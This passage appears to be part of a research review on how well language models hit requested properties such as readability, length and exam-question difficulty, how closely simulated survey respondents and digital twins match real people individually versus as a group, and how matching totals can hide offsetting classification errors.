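For ten possible values, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 104 samples. The chance that all 104 miss a particular value is at most 0.95¹⁰⁴, or about 0.005, so the chance that they miss at least one of the ten values is below 0.05. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works.

Cheng and colleagues tested three language models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, giving each five worked examples and up to five turns of feedback. When asked for texts of 1 to 10 characters, the best model, Gemma3-4B, could reliably reach 80% of the lengths. For sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. The task itself probably explains some of the shortfall, since few natural English sentences average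 ten letters per word.

A model can be controllable in this sense even if its outputs barely depend on what the user requests. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation from 0% to 100%, but the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1, so asking for 80% barely helped to get 80%. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it wasn't controllable because it failed after some openings. Cheng and colleagues therefore report correlations and average errors as well as coverage.

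Accuracy improves with size, at least among small models. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones came closer to the requested level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one prompt and no examples, the largest still had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random formality levels. Stating both the requested and the measured formality in the prompt didn't always fix such errors, and the next answer often overshot the target. The readability loop avoids this by discarding any edit that moves the text further from its target.

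### Broad traits and exact wording

A model that can make a text more enthusiastic may not be able to show that enthusiasm in a specified way. Xu and colleagues tested this in SteerEval with three levels of strictness. For enthusiasm, the strictest level requires the word "hooray".

The result depended on the method of control. *Activation steering* methods change the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. The scores, out of 4, combine how well the answer shows the trait, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent text. With Gemma-2-9B, the steering method DiffMean scored 2.76 at the loosest level and 0.07 at the strictest. RePS, the best steering method, fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Ordinary prompting scored about 3 at every level.

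Success on broad traits mostly carried over to specific ones with prompting, but not with activation steering. One exception for prompting was Llama 3.1 8B on language-feature requests. Without examples, its score for showing the trait fell from 3.01 at the middle level to 1.89 at the strictest. Three examples raised the strictest-level score to 2.86.

### Side effects on other properties

Asking a model to change one property of a text can also change others. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. They scored each property from 0 to 1 and measured the straight-line distance between the requested and actual combinations of scores. The median distance was 0.429 for GPT-4.1, the best model, and 0.770 for values chosen at random.

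They then split each error into a change of the wrong size in the requested direction and a change that nobody requested. Larger models were better at getting the size right but made nearly as many unrequested changes as smaller ones. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when it had to raise or lower both properties together, and 0.535 when it had to raise one and lower the other.

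Such links can make the mix of texts wrong even when each property has the right share. Suppose a publisher wants half of its texts to be hard and half to be formal, with all four combinations equally common. If the model makes all the hard texts formal and all the easy ones informal, both shares can be correct, but two of the combinations are missing.

### Labelling the difficulty of existing questions

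The difficulty of an exam question depends on the people answering it, so a program can't read it directly from the text. Some studies test *labelling*, in which a model estimates the difficulty of an existing question. Others test *generation*, in which a model writes a new question at a requested difficulty. Being good at labelling might help a model with generation, but it doesn't show that the model can write a question at the requested difficulty.

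In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models label the difficulty of exam questions. They used 1,443 questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, each already classified as easy, medium or hard. On 217 questions held back for testing, the best language model, GPT-4.1, labelled 61.8% correctly and had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.578. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered its kappa to 0.447. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled questions from the same admission test, reached a kappa of 0.625.

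Newer models did worse because they rated too many questions as easy. GPT-5.4 rated only 3 of the 65 hard questions as hard and 37 as easy. Its overall accuracy was 37.3%, barely above the 35.5% it would have scored by rating every question as easy. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model that can easily answer a question has trouble identifying why a student can't. In a separate test on 1,338 questions, telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433, which fits this explanation. The instruction made little difference to most other models and made some worse.

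The models' labels still partly track which questions are harder. At default settings, the rank correlation between labels and actual difficulty was 0.457 for GPT-5 and 0.503 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-5's kappa was less than half of GPT-4.1's. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for ten models on ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Their rankings were useful, but their estimates had the wrong overall level and spread, which simple recalibration could partly correct.

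Combining questions doesn't necessarily make the labels more useful. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports that the model's ratings were less closely related to students' results for whole programming exams than for single problems. Whole exams also differ in length and in the ability of the class, and these differences, rather than the ratings, may explain the weaker relationship.

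### Generating questions of a requested difficulty

An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, tested AI-generated questions in two university data science courses. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 378 multiple-choice questions in sets of two easy, two medium and two hard questions. Teachers used 311 of them in class, and 54 students gave 7,888 answers without seeing the difficulty labels.

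The correlation between a question's difficulty label and the share of students who got it wrong was 0.06. The labels matched the form of the questions much better. Questions labelled hard were longer, contained more numbers and usually asked for analysis, while those labelled easy asked for recall. Students didn't find questions with these features especially difficult, and they did slightly better on questions with longer answer options.

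The questions may have been too easy for a fair test, since about 70% of them had no wrong answers. With about 25 answers per question, even a question that 2% of students would miss has a 60% chance of showing no errors. Questions with no errors are tied in measured difficulty, but the correlation could still have reached nearly 0.8 if the labels had been evenly split and had put the questions in the right order. The study is good evidence that these labels were useless for these students, and weaker evidence about harder courses.

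Because student answers are expensive to collect, some researchers use programs in place of students. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that uses question-answering systems as "virtual learners" and rates the difficulty of questions from their mistakes. The ratings are then used to train a question-writing model. This assumes that questions that are hard for the systems are also hard for people. Asking a strong model to act as a weak student is even riskier. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a test of more than 20 models told to act as students of low, average or high ability. The models' performance did not consistently match the ability they were assigned.

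### Agreement between averages

A study can report near-perfect control without checking whether any single text hit its target. Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, had GPT-4o write Arabic essays at the CEFR levels and reported an agreement of 0.99 with the expected reading levels. The best prompt described the sentence structure suited to each level. (The abstract credits vocabulary constraints, but the prompts that included them scored lower.)

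Rabih and colleagues evaluated "aggregated profiles rather than individual essays". They averaged the essays at each level and compared the averages with those of a reference collection. About 94% of the reference essays were themselves synthetic.

The average of a set of essays can match the target even when many of the essays miss it. On the 19-level Arabic scale used in the study, the reference averages are 9.26 for A2, 11.03 for B1 and 11.81 for B2. If GPT-4o's B1 essays averaged exactly 11.03 and were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, only about 46% of them would be closer to the B1 average than to another level's.

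The measure of agreement, *cosine similarity*, is also very lenient, because it compares the pattern of differences from the mean and ignores their size. If GPT-4o's differences had the right pattern but were half the right size, the similarity would still be 1, the maximum, even though its A1 essays would average 9.26, the reference value for A2.

Even the averages missed their target at B1, where the similarity across all the linguistic features was −0.23 for the best prompt. Rabih and colleagues found that the B1 essays had shifted towards B2. They have released the essays, so other researchers could calculate a hit rate for single essays.

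### Was the mix right when single outputs missed?

Few studies of requested properties report both a hit rate and how far the mix of outputs was from the one requested. Some measure only the mix. *Struct-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic text, for example, compares the distributions of attributes such as topic and length in real and generated data. Most of the studies above score only single outputs or averages. Their published figures still give some evidence about the mix, and most of it suggests that the mix was wrong too.

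The mix can be right despite misses only if the errors cancel out, and models' errors tend to go in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues' first experiment spread its requests almost evenly over the five levels. Passages requested at Level 2 had an average grade near or below the bottom of the Level 1 range, those requested at Level 3 averaged in the Level 5 range, and those requested at Levels 4 and 5 averaged above the scale. Averages don't determine the exact mix, but Levels 3 and 4 were probably underrepresented. After the loop, at most 7.5% of the passages missed their requested level, so by the coupling inequality the total variation distance between the requested and realised mixes was at most 0.075.

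Requested lengths show a similar problem. *LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark for long texts, reports these averages for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Tokens requested | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 874 | 1,272 | 1,405 | 1,585 |

The longest requested length was eight times the shortest, but the longest texts averaged less than twice the length of the shortest. A batch with equal numbers of the four requests would contain far too many texts between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

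In An and Wang's classroom, two-thirds of the questions were supposed to be medium or hard. If the 311 questions used in class kept that split, students made no mistakes on at least 55% of the medium and hard ones, even assuming that everyone answered every easy question correctly. Image generators showed the same kind of bias when Cheng and colleagues asked for objects in the centre or one of the four corners, with each position equally likely. The models tended to put the objects in the centre. The saturation results come closest to a correct overall mix of individually wrong images, because the images covered the whole range but had almost no relation to the requests. However, covering the range doesn't show that each value appeared in the right proportion.

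The labelling study allows an exact comparison, although its target is the true mix of difficulties rather than a requested one. Wang and colleagues published the percentage of questions at each true difficulty level that received each label, which is enough to reconstruct the counts for the 217 test questions.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correct labels | TV from the true mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
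| True difficulty | 77 | 75 | 65 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 | 118 | 29 | 47.5% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 132 | 35 | 61.8% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 36 | 0 | 39.2% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 180 | 32 | 5 | 37.3% | 0.47 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did badly on both measures. GPT-4.1, however, labelled 31 more questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had a worse mix. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 29 medium and hard questions easy, which nearly offset the 36 easy questions it labelled medium or hard. GPT-4.1 labelled only 8 medium and hard questions easy, too few to offset the 35 easy questions it missed.

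## Do simulated respondents match real people one by one or only as a group?

Simulated respondents match real people better as a group than one by one. They predict fairly well which questions get high answers and which get low ones. But in a comparison across four datasets, they predicted individual answers less accurately than a baseline that gave everyone the average answer to each question. They often fail to match the group too, mainly because their answers vary too little.

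### From silicon samples to digital twins

One of the first claims, made by Argyle and colleagues in 2023, was that GPT-3's answers reproduced the opinions of many subgroups in an American election survey when the model was given descriptions of real participants. They called the simulated participants "silicon samples". *Mind the Gaps* notes that they compared distributions and didn't assess whether each answer matched the person described.

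In a 2024 study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to build an agent to simulate each one. The agents predicted the participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Researchers now call a simulated respondent built from one person's data a *digital twin*.

The 85% figure doesn't show how much the interviews contributed, because a constant baseline can also score high on this ratio. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) add that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

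Few studies have tested whether simulated respondents match real people one by one. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee classified 52 empirical papers that supported using language models in place of people. They counted 35 as testing only averages or other group-level results, 11 as testing distributions, and 6 as comparing predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported a constant baseline, which makes the same prediction for every participant. The criteria for an individual test were narrow, and some of the 35 papers examined personalisation in other ways.

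### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average human answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. They then split the deviation into a stable part, which returns when the person answers the question again, and noise, which doesn't.

Suppose the average support for a new tax is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one person answers 65, a deviation of +25. If the same person answers 55 a month later, some of that deviation was noise. We can estimate how much from repeated answers by many people to many questions, but not from two answers by one person.

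Only the deviations show whether a model can tell people apart, so Ahn and colleagues used the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations, which is the share of their variance that the predictions explain. The predictions came from earlier studies, or from models that those studies had released, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Constant baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
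|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy: new studies with people who already had digital twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500: more than 500 questions put to 2,058 Americans | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES: an American election survey from 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210: 210 social science experiments | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

An accuracy of 100 means exact agreement. The definitions differ slightly between datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

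The constant baseline outperformed the models in every row, but the models still captured much of the variation in average answers between questions. In the megastudy, the correlation between predicted and actual question averages was .774 across 133 questions.

In the shuffle test that Ahn and colleagues ran on the megastudy predictions, explained variance fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The predictions therefore contain real information about individuals, but very little.

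Noise in people's answers can't account for the shortfall. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable. No predictor can explain more than that, and the model explained 5.3%, about 9% of the maximum.

Most of the stable part came from reactions to specific questions, as when someone who favours most proposals firmly opposes one of them. These reactions accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and people's general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for the other 6.4. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so much of it is predictable, but someone who already has that answer has little need for a simulation.

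### Does a richer persona help?

A persona with more information about a person should make the model's predictions more specific to that person. Peng and colleagues tested this in the megastudy, a set of 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They recruited participants from Twin-2K-500 and had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions as each participant. The full persona contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text.

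| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, with distance measured as a share of the scale. Random answers score 0.629, so a score of 0.748 is only 0.119 better than random. The correlation compares people within each outcome. It is above zero even when the model has no personal information, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences.

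Hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance, but they raised the correlation by about a third. Peng and colleagues explain how both can happen using the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full personas might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the full personas put the two people in the right order. In the real data on this outcome, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

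Even with a full persona, the model's answers were also closer to its default answers than to the real people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.132 from its answers with demographics alone, 0.175 from its answers with no persona, and 0.252 from the real people's answers. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the twins rely on demographic stereotypes. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because human answers contain noise that no twin could match.

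On the same data, Ahn and colleagues found that simulated respondents explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations when given no personal information, 2.19% when given demographics, and 4.44% when given the full persona. Richer personas help, but they leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

A persona's length seems to matter less than its content. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long performed about as well as the full persona. Ahn and colleagues found that the summary explained less variance than the full persona at a temperature of zero (2.50% against 4.44%) but more at the default temperature (3.69% against 3.05%). *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes similarly mixed evidence from earlier work, in which summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy but summarising the Twin-2K-500 answers reduced it more.

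Changing the model didn't help either. With full personas, GPT-5 explained 2.19% of the variance in deviations and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, both less than GPT-4.1. Neither is among the leading models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The personas contain more information than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the records behind the personas. It explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations in the megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question, which the language models never saw. A researcher who has such answers can get better individual predictions from the regression.

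### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning produced the clearest case of individual-level and group-level fidelity diverging. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers and had it predict their answers in the megastudy. Ahn and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model with the ordinary GPT-4.1, using the same full personas and a temperature of zero.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
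|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, as a share of the human spread | 63% | 93% |
| Question-specific signal recovered, in percentage points of the variance in deviations | 4.31 | 1.71 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual question averages | .77 | .59 |
| Average error in the question averages, on a scale of 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 |

After fine-tuning, the simulated people differed from one another almost as much as real people do. But their differences matched those between the real people they represented much less closely, since the model recovered only about 40% as much of the question-specific signal as it had before fine-tuning. A researcher who checked only the spread would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the simulated people more realistic.

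The same thing happened in Twin-2K-500 with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1-mini. The spread rose from 58% to 72% of the human spread, while the recovered signal fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

The fine-tuned model in the megastudy had roughly the right spread around the wrong averages, so these results aren't a simple trade of individual accuracy for a better distribution. At a temperature of 0.7, its averages were much closer, about 10 points from the real ones. It still explained only 1.61% of the variance in deviations, compared with 3.05% for the ordinary model at its default temperature. The loss of individual signal therefore doesn't depend on the badly misplaced averages.

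Fine-tuning can also teach a model things about particular studies that don't carry over to new ones. On SocSci210, a model fine-tuned on 170 studies explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in those studies, but only 0.73% in 40 studies left out of its training. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.77% in the same 40 studies.

### A small pilot that improved both

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Beyond the Mean*. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half true and half false. The researchers treated 74 participants as a pilot sample and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392.

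For each person, they calculated a discernment score, which is the average rating of the true claims on a four-point scale minus the average rating of the false ones. They compared the predicted and real scores both as distributions, using the Wasserstein-1 distance, and person by person.

| Method | Distance between distributions | Correlation across people | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
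| Persona only, all claims in one prompt | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Persona only, one claim per prompt | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Five pilot participants as examples, all claims in one prompt | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Five pilot participants as examples, one claim per prompt | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, answers written as text | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, answers chosen by an added classifier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

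The last method, which used the open model Qwen3-8B, matched the distribution best and had the highest correlation, so fine-tuning doesn't have to destroy the individual signal. How the model gave its answers made a large difference, since the version that wrote them as text was among the worst on every measure.

The contrast with the megastudy may also be due to a difference in task. Choi and colleagues' model learned from 74 people's answers to the same 36 questions and then predicted how other people would answer them. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in the megastudy had to predict how people in its training data would answer new questions.

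Even so, a correlation of 0.37 explains only about 14% of the variance in discernment. The correlation can't be compared directly with the figures for single answers, because a score that averages many answers contains less noise and is easier to predict. The result also comes from one survey and one pilot sample.

The other methods show how poorly one measure can predict the other. Among the four prompting methods, the one that best matched the target distribution had the second-lowest correlation, 0.18. If Choi and colleagues had chosen a prompt by its distribution alone, they would have picked this one over one with a correlation of 0.31.

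### Better results on political opinions

Individual predictions are much better for some questions than for others. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about whether people supported various policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered question-specific signal accounting for 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. People's reactions were about equally stable in both sets, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The model recovered only 1.5 points when people were asked how many other Americans supported each policy.

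The contrast is similar in the election survey, where GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance in deviations for people's ideology and 19% for their party identification, but only 0.05% for patriotism. This is likely because personas usually contain facts closely related to party and ideology. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the personas lack the information needed for the other questions or the model fails to use it.

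Across the megastudy's outcomes, however, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in the political domain than elsewhere, and higher ones for questions about personality, cooperation and technology. This finding and the previous one come from different questions and statistical methods, but together they suggest that "political" is too broad a category to predict how well a model will do.

In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a poll of 1,500 American adults. He gave the model each person's demographics, ideology and party, and asked whether that person approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. The simulated approval rate was 39%, a good match for the 42% among the real people.

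But the model put about 20% of the real approvers and about 20% of the real disapprovers in the wrong group. Since 42% of the sample approved and 55% disapproved, it misclassified almost a fifth of the whole sample, though most of these errors cancelled out in the total. The model was still right about most people, which is unsurprising when the persona names their party. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome.

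Simulated respondents can also carry information about individuals when they get the group result wrong. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* compares real people with their simulated twins in 12 behavioural experiments. After removing the effect of the experimental condition, the median correlation between people and their twins was 0.028. The highest correlation, 0.260, was in an experiment on how people respond to proportions, where the treatment raised real people's answers by 0.22 standard deviations but slightly lowered the twins' answers.

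### Personality from people's own writing

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The test scores five traits from 1 to 5, and the researchers knew each person's real scores.

GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 when it answered one question at a time, compared with 0.68 for a random draw from a large reference population. The posts may not explain this improvement, because two smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, had errors of only 0.47 without being given any posts.

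A random draw is an easy baseline to beat. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, drawing at random from it gives an average absolute error about 1.41 times that of always guessing the mean. By that rule, if random draws have an error of 0.68, always guessing the mean would have an error of about 0.48, slightly lower than GPT-4's.

Di Cursi and colleagues then looked separately at people with low, middle and high scores. GPT-4's error for openness was about 0.2 for the highest quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that gave everyone a fairly high score would produce much the same pattern of errors. For the people who differed most from the rest, GPT-4 was less accurate than a random draw.

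The posts helped in some cases. They cut Llama's error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, although a random draw already had an error of only 0.75. GPT-4 also predicted agreeableness better with the posts than without them, especially for people with low scores. Giving the models more of a person's writing had no consistent effect.

In another test, the researchers gave the models each person's real trait scores and asked for matching answers to the questionnaire. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people with very high or low scores. The three smaller models often gave answers closer to the average. This test doesn't measure how well the models predict personality, since the prompt contained the scores, but it shows that inferring a person's traits is only part of the difficulty, because a model also has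 to turn those traits into the right answers. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones may do better.

### The group often fails too

Simulated groups are often unreliable too. If they were reliable, poor individual predictions would matter less to a pollster. In the megastudy, the twins' average answer differed from the real participants' by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that one would expect roughly the same error from asking only ten people.

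The most consistent fault of simulated answers is that they vary too little. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues found that the typical spread of simulated answers was 63% of the human spread in the megastudy, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210. It was 99% in the election survey, but that figure comes from four questions and one early model.

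Spreading out the simulated answers wouldn't fully correct them, because their distributions also have the wrong shape. In the megastudy, differences in shape, which shifting and stretching the predictions can't remove, accounted for about a third of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between real and simulated answers to a typical question.

Simulated respondents can miss whole kinds of answer that real people give. Song and Hong (2026) examined this in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, using a South Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated their ability to do 14 tasks on computers and mobile devices. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b 1,300 personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex as the population.

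Real people chose the lowest rating in 21.5% of answers about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, while the personas chose it in 0.2% and 0.3%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer task, but no persona did. Song and Hong tried removing an instruction against stereotypes, reversing the order of the options and adding information about how similar real people used their devices, but none of these changes made the personas produce the missing low ratings.

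Because of the missing answers, a test designer who relied on the simulated data would have wrongly merged the two lowest ratings and added only harder tasks, although the real population also needed easier ones. A standard check would not have revealed the problem, since the simulated answers were highly consistent with one another.

Models also tend to leave out uncertainty. Morris asked about a zoning proposal that was too recent for GPT-4o-mini to have learned about in training:

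| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the result, mainly by assigning an opinion to everyone who didn't have one. Estimates for subgroups can also be wrong even when the overall estimate is close. The model overestimated disapproval of Trump's performance by 5 points overall and by 15 points among Black Americans.

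Simulated respondents can score well on single judgements and still lose this variety. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares simulated shoppers with about 268,000 real Amazon reviewers. Personas based on a real reviewer's history had a rank accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, but they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the range of real preferences, as measured by Naeem and colleagues' coverage score.

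The simulated shoppers also had nearly identical preferences, with an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 (1 means identical), compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real reviewers. Both results are possible if most shoppers agree about most products, because a persona with typical tastes will then rank many products correctly for almost anyone. Basing the personas on real histories instead of free-form descriptions reduced one measure of their distance from the real distribution about thirtyfold, but most kinds of real shopper still had no simulated counterpart.

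## When does a match to the population mislead about single outputs?

A match to the population misleads when it depends on errors that happen to cancel out. The total can then be right while many single outputs are wrong, and a change in the mix of cases can make the total wrong too.

### A total that is right for one population

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 customer messages into complaints and other messages, and 300 of them are complaints. The model correctly labels 210 of the 300 but also labels 90 of the other 700 as complaints. Its total of 300 complaints is correct, although it has mislabelled 180 messages.

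A month later, only 100 of 1,000 messages are complaints. If the model's error rates stay the same, it finds 70 of the complaints and wrongly flags about 116 of the other 900 messages. It reports about 186 complaints, almost twice the real number. Yet it makes about 146 mistakes instead of 180, so its accuracy on single messages rises from 82% to 85%.

If t is the share of complaints that the model finds and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, then on average

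reported share = t × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, note that the reported share is correct at only one true share:

f ÷ (1 − t + f)

With t = 0.7 and f = 90/700, this share is 0.30. The first month's match therefore came from testing the model on a population with exactly this share of complaints.

Kloos and colleagues work on *quantification*, the branch of machine learning that estimates how common each category is without necessarily labelling each case correctly. In their example, a program looks for solar panels in satellite images and correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town where 100 of 1,000 houses have panels, it finds 98 of them and wrongly adds 27 other houses, for a total of 125. It misclassifies only 29 roofs, far fewer than the 180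 messages, but its total is 25% too high. The percentage error would be the same in a town ten times as large with the same share of panels. By the formula, the program's total would be right only in a town where 60% of the roofs had panels.

The problem is worst for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If the true share is 0.1% and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its flags are mistakes.

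Constant error rates also make changes look smaller than they are. Complaints fell by 200 between the two months, but the model's count fell by only 114. The change in the count is always t − f times the real change, and t − f is 0.57 here.

Correcting the count for the model's error rates would recover the true figure of 100 complaints, but only if those rates are the same in both months. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested this assumption with a program that detects appeals to 19 values, such as security and achievement. They compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, originally written in nine languages.

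Researchers adjusted a program that labels values in texts so that it found each value as often as experts had in a separate sample. Its overall total was then within 1% of the experts', but its totals for single languages were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. It got the differences between manifestos and news about right, but only because two errors cancelled. Missed and false labels tended to shrink the differences, while the program's extra false labels in the genre that used a value more often tended to widen them.

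The standard correction assumes equal error rates in both genres, so it removed the shrinkage but not the widening. The corrected differences were 2.6 to 3.9 times too large, depending on the version. In one case, a real difference of 10 percentage points became 30. Correcting each language's estimate with hand-labelled documents from that language worked much better and reduced the average error in a language's total to about 4%.

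This kind of correction doesn't work if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unreliable when t and f are close, because it divides by their difference.

### Matches with the wrong cause

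A simulation can resemble a population for reasons unrelated to how the population's members behave. Balog and Bakken (2026) found an extreme case in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, using reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. They told six language models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, and compared the distribution of simulated scores with that of the pupils' scores.

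| Source of answers | Average score | Jensen-Shannon divergence from real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 69% | |
| A separate group of real pupils | 66% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 38% | 0.518 |
| Six language models | 96% to 99% | 0.634 to 0.773 |

Random guessing came closer to the pupils' scores than any of the models did. Its average was 31 points too low, about as far off as the models' averages, which were 27 to 30 points too high. It came closer because its scores varied widely, as children's do, while nearly all the simulated pupils had almost perfect scores.

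Guessing also predicted which questions were hard for pupils better than the models did, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.24 to 0.33 for the models. The format of the questions probably explains this. Pupils did worst on questions that required ticking exactly the right set of boxes, and a guesser is unlikely to get those right either.

Balog and Bakken then tried to make the models more realistic. One method changed randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones until the models' average matched the pupils'. The correlation with question difficulty was then close to zero, because the added mistakes were spread evenly over easy and hard questions.

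A better method limited the model's memory. The model wrote down at most four facts from the text, then answered from its notes without access to the text. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this cut the divergence from 0.713 to 0.086, but raised the correlation with question difficulty only from 0.29 to 0.30. In another version, the model saw each question first and noted at most two relevant facts. The correlation rose to 0.45, but the divergence was 0.470. A researcher would therefore choose the first version to get realistic scores and the second to learn which questions are hard.

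Choosing the four facts at random worked about as well as having the model pick the most important ones, which suggests that most of the improvement came from limiting the information. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their results don't show that the simulation reads or remembers as a child does.

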